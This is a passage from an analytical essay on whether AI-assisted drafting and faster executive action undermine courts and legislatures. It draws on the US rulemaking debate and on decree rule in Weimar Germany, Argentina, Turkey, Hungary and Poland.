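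But the delay is partly the president's choice. The lawyer Pennington notes in *Administration Administration*, a commentary on the book, that agencies sometimes stall on purpose, but a determined enough president can go around them. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's staff sent agencies a draft order giving the White House power to review their regulations. It arrived at about 8 pm on a Friday, with comments due by 11 am on Monday, a public holiday. Reagan had already signed the order when department lawyers came to the White House on Tuesday to discuss the draft.

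The second Trump administration may have gone further. In *The Trump Executive Orders as "Radical Constitutionalism"* (Executive Functions), Goldsmith and Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, gathered signs in early 2025 that the administration was bypassing the Justice Department's legal review. They noted that the birthright citizenship order, which later lost in court, contradicted one of the department's opinions.

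The length of a White House regulatory review depends on more than the number of rules under review. A review typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. Reviews were shorter in the early 1990s, when the White House had considerably more rules to review. An administration can also ask for less scrutiny. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) describes a White House memo calling on agencies to streamline the repeal of regulations.

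A signed executive order may achieve nothing. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered every agency to deliver "emergency price relief" to Americans. Two days later, as Rudalevige recounts, the White House published a fact sheet praising him for delivering it, although prices had not fallen. Rudalevige also reports that by mid-2025 almost a quarter of the text of the average Trump order was press-release language with no legal force. A language model can produce any amount of such text, but adding it doesn't give an order more legal force.

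### The missed deadlines of 2026

In December 2025, after the Senate had rejected the White House's proposal, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to complete three tasks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The Commerce Department had to publish a list of burdensome state laws, which the Justice Department could then challenge. Commerce also had to set conditions that could deny broadband money to states with such laws.

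On 24 April, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the agencies had neither completed nor announced any of the three. The Federal Communications Commission couldn't start its task either, because its deadline ran from the publication of Commerce's list. One other part of the order, a proposal for a national AI law, was ready by then, but it was four pages long and needed Congress to act on it.

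The FTC eventually proposed a statement and invited comments on it until 31 July (FTC, 2026). Its main example was a Colorado law that the December order had also singled out. Colorado had already dropped the original version. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the law as revised, while Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes it as repealed. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) criticizes the statement for barely arguing for overriding state laws, which was what Trump had asked for. By June, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

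A shortage of writing tools is an unlikely explanation. The same issue of Axios reported that six in ten of the 2,060 senior staff surveyed in Congress, the administration and federal agencies said they used AI at least once a day. A model could read every state AI law and draft a list of the burdensome ones in an afternoon. But the agencies still had to choose which states to confront and find a legal theory that would survive in court. Axios called these tough assignments on a tight timeline.

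This is only one order, and it was unusually hard to carry out because it asked agencies for new legal arguments. The tariffs went much faster. Customs officers began collecting the one on Chinese goods three days after Trump announced it. Orders take longest to carry out when they need such arguments or the cooperation of people outside the federal government.

### Testing the view

Party loyalty explains how Congress acts much better than it explains how courts rule. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government*, an essay from Trump's first term, expressed doubt that conservative justices would challenge him. Republican presidents appointed six of the nine current justices, including three appointed by Trump, so the rulings against his tariffs and his birthright citizenship order each needed votes from at least two Republican appointees. Lower-court judges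 have also ruled against presidents of the party that appointed them. John Coughenour, the judge who first blocked the birthright citizenship order, was a Reagan appointee. The three trade judges who ruled unanimously against the tariffs in May 2025 were appointed by Reagan, Obama and Trump, respectively. These are prominent cases, and a proper test would compare how Republican and Democratic appointees ruled across all the lawsuits.

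The first Trump administration's many defeats over regulations came largely from careless procedure. This also poses a problem for the view that politics decides whether checks hold, because AI could help prevent such defeats by checking, for example, whether an agency has answered the significant comments and given reasons for its decision.

AI might also speed up clearance. A model could summarize seventeen agencies' objections overnight, suggest compromise wording and identify conflicts with earlier legal opinions. Presidents would then get some of the protection of a careful review without months of waiting. But agencies could use the same models to write longer and better objections, and somebody would still have to settle the disputes. Staffing is a harder problem, since AI can process applications but can't inspect a factory or arrest anyone. It also can't supply money that Congress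 has refused to provide.

If politics decides whether checks hold, a court or legislature that wants to stop a measure, and has the legal power to do so, should normally manage it in time. The strongest evidence against this would be a court or legislature that had the will and the power but failed because it was too busy. For instance, judges might postpone urgent challenges because other urgent ones had filled their calendars, while the government deported the plaintiffs or closed the agencies they worked for. An opposition majority might schedule votes against a series of decrees and run out of sitting days. The legislative example applies only where decrees stay in force unless the legislature rejects them, which is not the case in Italy or Brazil.

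The tariffs come close to being a counterexample, since the government kept collecting them for almost nine months after judges first ruled against them. But the volume of orders had little to do with the delay, because the courts chose to pause their own rulings and weren't forced to by their workload.

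## The case for faster executive action

Defenders of a faster executive blame much of the delay in government on unelected people, and they would see it as a benefit if AI drafting shortened that delay.

### Energy in the executive

The classic defence is Alexander Hamilton's *The Federalist 70*, which he published in a New York newspaper on 15 March 1788 to win support for the proposed Constitution. "Energy in the executive is a leading character in the definition of good government," he wrote. He argued that a feeble executive carries out the laws feebly, which is bad government whatever the theory behind it. In his view, energy required a single person in charge, a long enough term, adequate financial support and sufficient powers. He devoted the essay to the first, arguing that one person can act with a decisiveness, secrecy and speed that diminish as more people share the decision.

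Hamilton opposed splitting the presidency between two people or making the president get a council's consent. He was not asking for freedom from Congress or the courts. He also thought a single executive was safer, because members of a council can blame each other for a bad decision, whereas a leader who acts alone "will be more narrowly watched and more readily suspected".

AI drafting weakens that reassurance because an unpopular order is easier to hide among hundreds of others. A president whose staff used a language model could also blame the model for a bad order, much as a governor could blame his council.

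Hamilton praised speed mainly in executive work, such as defending the country and "the steady administration of the laws". He thought haste usually did harm in a legislature, where disagreement can improve a measure before it becomes law. His essay therefore supports a president who carries out a statute quickly, but offers much less support to one who uses an order to settle a question Congress has left open. Trump's emergency tariffs were an energetic use of executive power, but Congress had not authorized them.

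The difference between making law and carrying it out is often unclear, because Congress lets agencies fill in so much of the law. *Rulemaking Then and Now* points out that Congress meant the modest procedures of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act for agencies that had less lawmaking power than they later acquired. An agency that decides how much of a chemical workers may breathe is carrying out a statute, but it is also making a choice that a legislature might debate for months. Hamilton's reasons for deliberation apply to that choice too.

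### The voters' mandate

Modern defenders also appeal to democracy, since the whole country elects the president and nobody elects the officials who work under him. The Constitution gives him the executive power, and the theory of the unitary executive holds that those officials are there to help him use it. On the defenders' view, an official who stalls an order thwarts the voters, and so does a group that sues to hold up a policy until the next election. Kovacs (2018), in *Rules About Rulemaking and the Rise of the Unitary Executive*, objects to the theory but reports that presidents now act on it, even where a statute gives a power to a particular officer. The Supreme Court has accepted a good part of the theory, most recently in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rozenshtein worries that AI could give presidents in practice the control that the theory gives them in principle.

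The Trump administration defends its own record in similar terms. The White House's *365 WINS IN 365 DAYS* (2026) claimed "a resounding mandate" on the first anniversary of Trump's return to office. On 3 November 2026, midterm election day, the White House posted a video praising the "flurry of executive orders" on his first day and a pace that had not slowed since, according to the automatic transcript in Semblen's *A pace that has yet to slow* (2026). Ten days later, the White House's *Trump Administration Delivers Record-Setting Results Through Executive Action* (2026) credited his leadership with "historic results for the American people in just 21 months". The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had already told The Washington Times (2026) that he had done what he said he would do "in just record time".

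These are statements of position, and they treat speed as an achievement in itself. It is less clear that the orders changed much. A former Republican White House official told The Washington Times that policy changes had been limited: "Spending remains the same. Taxes remain the same." The video also celebrates the big tax and spending law of July 2025, which Congress passed. Trump's approval rating fell from 47 percent at his inauguration to 36 percent that November. Many things affect approval ratings, but the fall counts somewhat against an argument based on what voters want.

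A mandate also can't make an order lawful. Trump had campaigned openly on tariffs and on restricting birthright citizenship, so his orders on them had a stronger claim to a mandate than most of his others, but he lost both cases. An election decides who will use the president's powers but doesn't add to them. Members of Congress also have mandates, some more recent than the president's.

The complaint that lawsuits delay policies is stronger when a policy turns out to be legal. Courts blocked versions of Trump's travel ban for much of 2017 before the Supreme Court upheld one. But the administration had rewritten the ban twice by then, so it's hard to say how much of the delay kept a lawful policy from taking effect.

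Presidents who govern by order also risk losing their work quickly. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda with a single order. His successor could revoke his orders the same way, and a language model could draft the list in minutes. *America First in Action* (2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with the administration, counted more than 300 executive actions in the first year. It reported that nearly a quarter were already in statute, which it said made them "long-lasting reforms". A later president might be able to undo the other three quarters or more alone.

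Revoking an order doesn't always reverse its effects, however. More than 200,000 federal employees left during Trump's first year back in office, and a new president can't bring them back just by signing an order. The prospect of reversal is therefore a much better safeguard against a hasty change in policy than against mass dismissals or the closure of an agency.

### Whether rulemaking has become too slow

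A more practical complaint is that regulations take too long to issue. Administrative lawyers call this ossification, a term that Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, used at a conference in 1990. The 1946 act had required little more than notice and comment and a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In the early 1970s, judges began to take what they called a "hard look" at rules, expecting agencies to explain their decisions in detail, consider alternatives and answer important objections. Presidents and Congress then added requirements for economic analysis.

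McGarity (1992) argued in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* that these burdens were delaying rules and leading agencies to abandon proposals or issue informal guidance without public comment. When the Federal Trade Commission began issuing general rules in 1962, it usually took one to two years to finalize a proposed rule. McGarity thought that by 1992 an average rule might take five years, which is longer than a four-year presidential term.

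Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested the claim by collecting the notice-and-comment rules that the Interior Department's agencies proposed from 1950 to 1990. Their *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) compared rules proposed before 1976 with those proposed afterwards. The agencies finished about 80 percent of the earlier rules within 200 days of proposing them and 90 percent within a year. They finished only 40 percent of the later rules within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and took about two years to reach 90 percent.

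So rules did become slower, but they rarely took as long as McGarity feared. Only 17 rules, less than 1 percent, took five years or more. The agencies also issued over 50 percent more rules a year in the later period and still completed about 88 percent of their proposals, compared with 89 percent before. Yackee and Yackee's earlier *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), which covered all active federal agencies from 1983 to 2006, also found little sign of ossification. In their government-wide data, the median rule took 12 months from proposal to completion, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013).

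Richard Pierce, another administrative law scholar, replied that the Yackees had left out the time agencies spend preparing a proposal. This stage is long because courts expect a proposal to be close to the final rule. Pierce's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2014) reports that the few studies that include it put the total at six to eight years. He also argues that the problem is with economically significant rules, those with an annual effect of $100 million or more, and that a dataset full of routine rules can't show much about them.

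McGarity had by then narrowed his claim. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee (2013), he accepted that the process worked reasonably well for minor rules and even for many major ones, but said it failed for "high stakes" rules that companies would spend heavily to resist. His example was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which had issued no important new limit on a workplace chemical since 2001. In August 2013 the agency proposed a limit for silica dust, which it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year, and it issued the final rule in 2016.

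The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. The Yackees' figures are good evidence that most rules move at a tolerable pace, and Pierce and McGarity make a good case that some of the most important ones don't. But McGarity selects his high-stakes rules partly by how hard companies fight them, so their slowness is unsurprising. White House review doesn't seem to be the main cause of the delay, since it took between 3 and 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules in five sample years from 2002 to 2012, according to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016).

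Some of the extra time also went into better explanations. The Yackees found that the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the service could respond to every comment on a rule by saying only that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". A 1986 rule on structures and signs in Lafayette Park, across the street from the White House, came with nearly 6,000 words on the comments and another 6,000 on the rule's history and the reasons for it. Protesters who wanted to challenge the rule could therefore see why the service had adopted it.

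Kovacs gives even people who fear presidential power a reason to want faster rulemaking. She argues that when agencies can't respond to an election in time, presidents make the decisions themselves. On immigration, she writes, Ronald Reagan left policy to Congress, Barack Obama changed enforcement priorities and Trump issued a proclamation. She wants the courts to drop the requirements they added to the 1946 act. Her argument is plausible, but presidents have other reasons to act alone, including the advantages Howell described, and a president who enjoys issuing orders might keep issuing them even if agencies became quicker.

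### Help for a smaller civil service

The case for AI drafting is stronger for regulations than for executive orders, which are much shorter. Agencies publish over 2,000 final regulations a year on average, according to GAO, Congress's audit office, and they now have far fewer people to write them. *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, a study of economically significant rules, found that agencies tended to finish sooner when a wider range of staff worked closely on a rule. An agency that has lost its economists or scientists may therefore slow down more than would be expected from the number of departures.

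A model could sort thousands of comments, find the objections that need an answer and draft the replies. McGarity wrote in 1992 that assembling the record and drafting the explanations "may well be the most time-consuming aspect of informal rulemaking". Suppose, for illustration, that a rule takes six years to make, that this work takes up half of that time, and that AI reduces it to almost nothing. The rule would then take about three years, so a president could finish it within one term. If the work took up only a fifth of the time, the rule would still take almost five years.

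Either party could benefit from faster rulemaking. McGarity, a former president of the Center for Progressive Reform, wants stronger protection for workers, while the Trump administration mostly wants fewer rules, but both complain that rulemaking is too slow. A Democratic president who took office in 2029 might inherit depleted agencies and a long list of rules to restore, and would probably find AI as useful as Trump's Transportation Department hopes it will be.

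The danger, as with the order Carter's aide wanted, is that nobody would have thought about the contents. A long and careful reply to a comment used to be some evidence that an official had considered it. If a model wrote the reply and no official had considered the comment, the public would be little better off than in 1959. The time saved on drafting would be a gain if officials spent some of it reading the comments that might change their minds.

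### Using AI to repeal rules

Faster executive action can also mean less government. Most regulations give officials something to enforce, so repealing one often reduces the executive's power over people and businesses. McGarity told the Senate that agencies seldom revisit their old rules because writing rules is so expensive and unpleasant. A model could search regulations for obsolete requirements and draft the repeals. If it helped an agency abolish a pointless licensing requirement, officials would lose the power to refuse that licence, so the repeal would be hard to describe as executive aggrandizement.

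But some rules restrain the government itself. A rule that limits when an agency may dismiss its staff or reject an application protects people from arbitrary decisions, and repealing it gives officials more discretion. Other rules carry out what Congress ordered, and a president who repeals one without replacing it can defeat much of a statute's purpose without a vote in Congress. The number of rules repealed is therefore a poor measure of an AI-assisted programme of repeal unless it is broken down by the kind of rule.

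An agency normally has to justify a repeal as it would a new rule. In 1981 the Reagan administration scrapped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that the agency had not given adequate reasons. Lawyers widely read the decision as endorsing the hard look doctrine, and it is the case most often blamed for slowing new regulations, even though it concerned the repeal of an existing one. If courts relaxed the doctrine, as Kovacs would like, agencies could write rules more quickly, but a president could also repeal them more easily.

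## What speed and volume achieved in Germany, Argentina, Turkey, Hungary and Poland

Governments issued decrees in large numbers long before language models could write them, and in some countries parliament and the courts lost much of their power in the same years. But there are few examples of legislators or judges who had the will and the power to stop a measure and ran out of time.

### Germany, 1930 to 1932

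Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution allowed the president to issue emergency decrees, a form of decree-law, when public safety was in danger. A decree stood unless the Reichstag, the national parliament, cancelled it by a simple majority. But the president could dissolve the Reichstag and call an election.

From 1930 decrees quickly took the place of laws. Historians' counts differ slightly, but not enough to change the trend.

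| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 42 |
| 1932 | 5 | 60 to 66 |

Schneider (1953) gives the number of laws for 1930 and the number of decrees for 1931. For 1932, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts 60 decrees, while Fablepool's *Weimar Germany 1930–33* counts 66 decrees and five laws.

The decisive clash between the Reichstag and the government over emergency decrees came in July 1930, when there were hardly any, so their volume did not overwhelm the Reichstag. On 16 July the Reichstag rejected part of Chancellor Heinrich Brüning's plan to close the budget deficit, by 256 votes to 193, and his government put the whole plan into force by decree. Borowsky (2005), in *Zerstörung oder Zusammenbruch?*, notes that no government had ever turned a rejected bill into an emergency decree, and that most legal scholars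 thought it unlawful. On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221, according to *July 1930*, part of Weimarer Republik e.V.'s chronology of the period. Brüning had President Paul von Hindenburg dissolve the Reichstag at once, and within days the government issued a harsher version of the decree.

The Reichstag could hardly have acted faster. It lost because the president could dissolve it, and he could have done so even if it had had ten times the staff.

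The election that followed made the next Reichstag less willing to resist. The Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, still the largest party, disliked Brüning's spending cuts, but Borowsky explains that they feared losing more voters in another election. They also governed Prussia, by far the largest German state, in coalition with Brüning's Centre Party, and might have lost power there if they had brought him down. So when other parties moved to repeal a new set of decrees that December, the Social Democrats voted against the motion, as Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1930* records. It failed by 292 votes to 254.

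That result comes from the index to the Reichstag's records, which the Bavarian State Library has put online (Bayerische Staatsbibliothek's *Ausnahmezustand und Notverordnungen*). The index also covers 1931, when there were many more decrees. In a single sitting that October, the Reichstag voted on decrees issued from June to October and refused to repeal any of them. It also rejected, by 335 votes to 233, a motion to repeal every emergency decree issued since 10 February, about thirty in all. Issuing many decrees gives them little protection from a parliament that can repeal them all in one motion, and here the motion would have passed if 52 members had switched sides.

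The decree of 5 June had been in force for four months when the Reichstag's recess ended in October. The recess had lasted since March because most parties preferred not to recall the Reichstag, and the number of decrees had little to do with it.

In September 1932 a majority of the Reichstag did want to resist. Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, had issued two economic decrees on 4 and 5 September, one of which let employers cut some wages. On 12 September, 512 of the 560 members who voted supported a Communist motion against the decrees, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *September 1932*. Papen had already put a dissolution order on the desk of the Reichstag's president, Hermann Göring, who ignored it until the vote was over. The vote therefore had no legal effect, and Germany held another election in November.

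The best German example of speed defeating a check was a single decree. On 20 July 1932 Hindenburg removed the government of Prussia, where about three fifths of Germans lived, and put Papen in charge. The Prussian ministers went to court, and in October the judges found the takeover only partly legal, according to Weimarer Republik e.V. By then Papen's officials had been running the Prussian police and ministries for three months, and they stayed. But the court was weak to begin with. According to an article in the legal magazine *Justice*, the lack of a constitutional court with clear powers of review was among the reasons the republic fell.

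Germany had been through a comparable wave of decrees from 1919 to 1923. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees in those years, along with six acts in which the Reichstag gave the government power to legislate. That is somewhat more decrees than in 1930 to 1932, though over five years. The republic was dealing with uprisings, hyperinflation and a French occupation of the Ruhr, and parliament went back to passing laws once these crises had passed. The president then was Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat who supported the republic.

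Hindenburg's intentions explain the end of parliamentary government in Germany much better than the number of decrees does. According to Borowsky, Hindenburg's circle was describing the government it wanted as "anti-parliamentary" in January 1930, two months before Brüning took office. Hindenburg had refused to let Brüning's Social Democratic predecessor use Article 48. Historians still argue about whether the parties gave up on parliamentary government or the right destroyed it on purpose, but neither explanation depends on the number of decrees.

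In Germany, then, the speed was mostly a symptom, though it may also have done some damage over time. The Reichstag met 94 times in 1930 and only 13 times in 1932, and voters had less reason to defend a parliament that passed five laws a year. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum argues that the habit of ruling by decree reduced public confidence in the system and became hard to break.

### Argentina under Menem

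Argentine presidents issued decree-laws, called decrees of necessity and urgency, even before the constitution provided for them in 1994. Ferreira Rubio and Goretti (2000), in *Executive-Legislative relationship in Argentina*, found that constitutional presidents issued no more than twenty between 1853 and 1983. Raúl Alfonsín issued ten more in the next five and a half years. Carlos Menem, who took office in July 1989 during a severe economic crisis, issued 545 in ten years. In 1991, his busiest year, he issued 85, or roughly one every four days. Menem's decrees created taxes, repealed laws and changed private contracts.

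Argentina's Congress took no action on 88 percent of the decrees Menem issued before a constitutional reform in August 1994, and it repealed about 2 percent. Ferreira Rubio and Goretti explain this inaction much as Moe and Howell explained the US Congress's: each decree had already taken effect and was hard to reverse, and Menem could veto a repeal.

Volume might have contributed too. Menem acknowledged only 166 of his first 335 emergency decrees as such. The rest looked like ordinary decrees but changed or repealed laws, so somebody in Congress had to read them closely to discover that they were legislation. A busy Congress could easily miss some.

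But Menem's second term provides rough evidence against the idea that Congress was too busy to respond. He issued about 70 emergency decrees a year from 1990 to 1993 and only about 36 a year from 1995 to 1998. With half as many decrees to review, an overworked Congress should have responded to a larger share of them. Instead, the share it did not act on rose to 92 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the 1994 reform wrote emergency decrees into the constitution, which may have made legislators more relaxed about them, but the figures still don't suggest overwork. The reform also required Congress to pass an act setting out how it would review the decrees, and Congress had not done so by the time Menem left office.

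Party control explains the inaction better. Menem's Justicialist Party had a majority in the Senate from December 1989 and was the largest party in the lower house, sometimes with half the seats. His successor, Fernando de la Rúa, faced an opposition majority in the Senate, and Ferreira Rubio and Goretti expected the Senate to be much less passive under him. Yet in his first five months de la Rúa issued almost as many emergency decrees as Menem had in his. Most adjusted the budget or cancelled decrees Menem had issued. Menem had also often threatened to issue a decree when Congress resisted a bill, but de la Rúa didn't. An opposition-controlled Senate may therefore affect what a president uses decrees for more than how many he issues.

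*Government Capacities and Policy Making by Decree in Latin America*, which compares Argentina with Brazil, argues that a president's power to change the law by decree depends on the rules for approving decrees, the size of his support in the legislature and the strength of his veto. The number of decrees is not among these factors, and the model wasn't built to test whether it matters, but the three factors account for most of what happened under Menem.

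The courts did not stop Menem either. In January 1990 he issued a decree that replaced fixed-term bank deposits with ten-year government bonds. Luis Peralta, a saver, sued. In April Congress enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, and Menem's appointees soon had a majority. In December the Court upheld the decree. It reasoned that there had been a real emergency and that Congress, which knew about the decree, had not decided otherwise. The US Supreme Court had used similar reasoning in *Midwest Oil*, but in that case Congress had tolerated hundreds of orders over decades. The Argentine court relied on a few months of silence from a friendly Congress.

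Menem issued the great majority of his emergency decrees after Congress had enlarged the Court, so their volume can't explain why the Court was weak. He more likely issued so many because he expected to win in court. *When the President Governs Alone* (1998), an earlier chapter by Ferreira Rubio and Goretti, concludes that neither Congress nor the judiciary effectively opposed the expansion of his power.

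Speed helped Menem, because savers had lost access to their deposits long before the ruling and each decree was harder to reverse than a bill would have been to block. But the main causes were the reliable support of his party and the Court. The party explanation has a weakness, because the pattern survived several changes of government. A default that favours the president seems to work for presidents of any party. According to the Buenos Aires Times, both chambers rejected only one of the 344 emergency decrees issued from 2011 to 2024.

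### Turkey, 2016 to 2018

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried and failed to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government. The government declared a state of emergency five days later and kept it in place for two years. During that time the cabinet, chaired by Erdoğan, could issue decree-laws.

Turkey's government issued only a little over thirty decrees during its two-year emergency, far fewer than Menem, but that number understates their effect. The decrees came with long lists of names, and everyone listed lost their job. One decree on 1 September 2016 dismissed about 50,000 people, many of them teachers. By the end of the emergency, the government had dismissed more than 125,000 public employees this way, without hearings or individual reasons, and permanently barred them from public service.

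Turkey's parliament was supposed to debate each decree within thirty days. It approved five in the autumn of 2016 and left most of the others until early 2018. Erdoğan's party held a comfortable majority and the decrees stayed in force in the meantime, so the delay did not hurt him.

Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled quickly when the main opposition party challenged some of the first emergency decrees. In October 2016, less than three months into the emergency, it held that it had no power to review them. The constitution bars challenges to emergency decrees in that court, but in 1991 the Court had checked whether a decree really dealt with the emergency before treating it as exempt. It now abandoned that approach. The judges had strong reasons, unrelated to their workload, to avoid a confrontation. Two of the seventeen were in detention, and the authorities had suspended more than 2,700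 other judges and prosecutors the day after the coup attempt.

People on the lists then had almost no way to appeal. In January 2017 another decree created a seven-member commission to hear their appeals. The prime minister and other ministers chose five of the members. In June the European Court of Human Rights, which had thousands of Turkish cases waiting, rejected a dismissed teacher's case because he had not first applied to the commission, even though it was not yet accepting applications. The commission issued its first decisions in December 2017 and its last in January 2023. It received about 127,000 applications and upheld roughly one in seven.

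That works out at around 2,100 decisions a month. At a steady pace, the average applicant would have waited two and a half years from the day the commission began deciding cases. Most had been dismissed more than a year before that day. Even a teacher who won had usually been out of work for years. If the government had needed to examine each case before dismissing anyone, and had worked at the commission's pace, the dismissals it made by list in two years would have taken five.

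In Turkey, volume did real harm through the backlog, which the government created by dismissing people in bulk and sending them all to one small body while the Constitutional Court declined to intervene. Speed greatly helped the purge, but the Court's refusal and the arrests came first, and with them in place the government could have dismissed people more slowly and still met little resistance.

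A language model would have been little help in drafting the decrees, since a list of names needs almost no drafting. It would most likely have been used to write a plausible individual reason for each of the 125,000 dismissals. With those reasons, the dismissals would have looked more lawful and taken the commission longer to review.

### Hungary and Poland

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010. Changing the constitution took two thirds, so Orbán did not need decrees. By the end of the year, his government had filled important agencies with loyalists, restricted the media and reduced the Constitutional Court's powers, according to *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Carrier and Carothers 2025).

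The last of these happened quickly. On 26 October 2010 the Court acted promptly and struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments to public employees. Fidesz responded the same day by proposing to remove most budget and tax laws from the Court's review, and parliament amended the constitution to do so three weeks later.

Fidesz then introduced an entirely new constitution on 14 March 2011, and parliament passed it on 18 April. Fidesz politician József Szájer boasted that he had written much of it on his iPad. Fidesz also had individual members introduce many of its important bills, because government bills required prior consultation and members' bills did not. The work of drafting evidently had not held earlier governments back.

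Poland's Law and Justice party had a smaller majority when it took office in November 2015, with 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house. That was too few to amend the constitution, so the Constitutional Tribunal could still strike down its laws. Within weeks the party replaced judges the previous parliament had elected. On 22 December the lower house passed a law that required the Tribunal to have thirteen of its fifteen judges present for most important cases, decide by a two-thirds majority, and hear cases in the order they arrived.

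That last rule is especially relevant to the argument about backlogs, because it stopped the judges from taking the most urgent cases first. A challenge to a new law would have had to wait behind every older case, however trivial. Law and Justice changed how the queue worked with one short statute and a majority to pass it, and got much the same effect as flooding the Tribunal with measures would have had.

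The Tribunal ignored the new procedure and struck the law down on 9 March 2016. The government refused to publish the judgment, which under Polish law kept it from taking effect. That refusal, rather than any lack of time to rule, ended the Tribunal's role as a serious check. Over the following year Law and Justice appointed enough judges to control the Tribunal.

Speed could also backfire. In July 2017, Poland's parliament passed a bill to remove most of the Supreme Court's judges, about ten days after members introduced it. Large crowds protested, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the government, vetoed it two days later. Parliament passed a revised version that December. The haste gained the government nothing and seems to have alarmed people who might have overlooked a slower change.

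Hungary later came to depend on decrees too. In March 2020 parliament allowed the government to keep its pandemic decrees in force past fifteen days without the usual vote. In May 2022 it amended the constitution so that a war in a neighbouring country could justify an emergency, and the government immediately declared one over the war in Ukraine. Parliament then renewed it repeatedly. Orbán had a two-thirds majority throughout and could have passed nearly all of the decrees as laws, so they mainly saved him time and debate. They did little further damage to the checks on his government, which were already weak.

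The last extension of rule by decree that Viktor Orbán's majority approved ran until 13 May 2026, a month after he lost the election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. A new government could end rule by decree by not asking for another extension. Undoing the constitutional changes of 2010 and 2011, including the hastily adopted constitution, was much harder because it required two thirds of parliament.

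In both countries speed helped a disciplined majority by leaving opponents, journalists and foreign governments little time to object before the next change. Speed mattered more in Poland because Law and Justice had a smaller majority and needed to disable the Tribunal before it could rule on the rest of the programme. Hungary's two-thirds majority could probably have reached the same result in twice the time.

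### How pace varied between countries

Carrier and Carothers compared the first seven months of Trump's second term with Hungary, Poland, Turkey, Brazil, Ecuador, El Salvador and India. Most of the other leaders moved gradually. Erdoğan came to power promising democratic reforms and European Union membership. The major changes to Turkey's courts and presidency came in referendums in 2010 and 2017. India's Narendra Modi put pressure on journalists and campaign groups step by step over a decade. Correa moved fast against Ecuador's Congress in 2007 because his opponents controlled it, then slowed down once he had an assembly on his side.

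The governments of Hungary and Poland moved faster, doing much of the damage within their first year, and the United States moved faster still. Carrier and Carothers found that Trump's early measures to control the federal workforce were comparable to those Hungary took over a year. His administration began defying judges within weeks, whereas Poland's government took months to openly reject the legitimacy of its courts. Trump also acted against officials, courts, Congress and civil society at once, while other leaders had usually taken on one institution at a time.

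They also rated the damage, and that ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking by speed. The United States had moved fastest, but its democracy had suffered less than most of the others. Trump had changed few laws and no part of the constitution, while Turkey's slower changes went much deeper. If speed itself broke down checks, the United States should have been among the most damaged.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Carrier and Carothers compared seven months in the United States with as much as two decades in other countries, and the American damage could have caught up later. American institutions were also older and harder to change, so the same speed might have done more harm in Ecuador. Pace also depends on the period chosen. Turkey moved slowly over twenty years as a whole, but extremely fast in the autumn of 2016.

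They attribute Trump's reliance on orders partly to weakness. His party's majorities in Congress were narrow, most bills needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and amending the constitution was practically impossible. Orbán had none of these problems. Brüning and Papen governed by decree because they had no majority at all. Many decrees can therefore mean that a leader can't get laws passed, although Menem often could have.

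Carrier and Carothers think the pace was dangerous because acting on every level at once made it especially hard for opponents to identify the illiberal measures and respond to them. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. One way to measure it would be to count how often opponents missed a deadline or dropped a good case because they had too many other cases, and lawsuits are better evidence of that than comparisons between countries.

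### The problem with choosing failures

All five countries became well known because their checks failed, so they are a poor sample for finding out why checks fail. Carrier and Carothers acknowledge that their seven comparisons don't represent the full range of cases.

Such a sample can mislead, as this invented example shows. Suppose 60 of 100 governments act fast, 40 act slowly, and checks fail in a fifth of each group, giving 12 fast failures and 8 slow ones. Someone who studied only the failures would find that 60 percent involved fast governments and might well blame speed, though speed made no difference. To avoid this mistake, they would also need to look at the 48 fast governments whose checks held.

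Some governments have acted quickly without disabling their legislatures and courts. Germany itself did so in the early 1920s. Italian governments have regularly issued decree-laws for decades while parliament and the courts kept working. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted to end it within hours. These cases suggest that legislatures and courts can survive a good deal of speed, but nobody has counted such cases systematically, and these may also be a biased selection.

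The same problem limits the case against speed as a cause. In each of the five countries, the government had a loyal majority, a friendly or frightened court, or the power to send parliament home. None of them shows how volume would affect an independent court and an opposition majority that were determined and able to resist. The absence of such a case could mean that volume rarely matters or that no government has yet produced enough of it.

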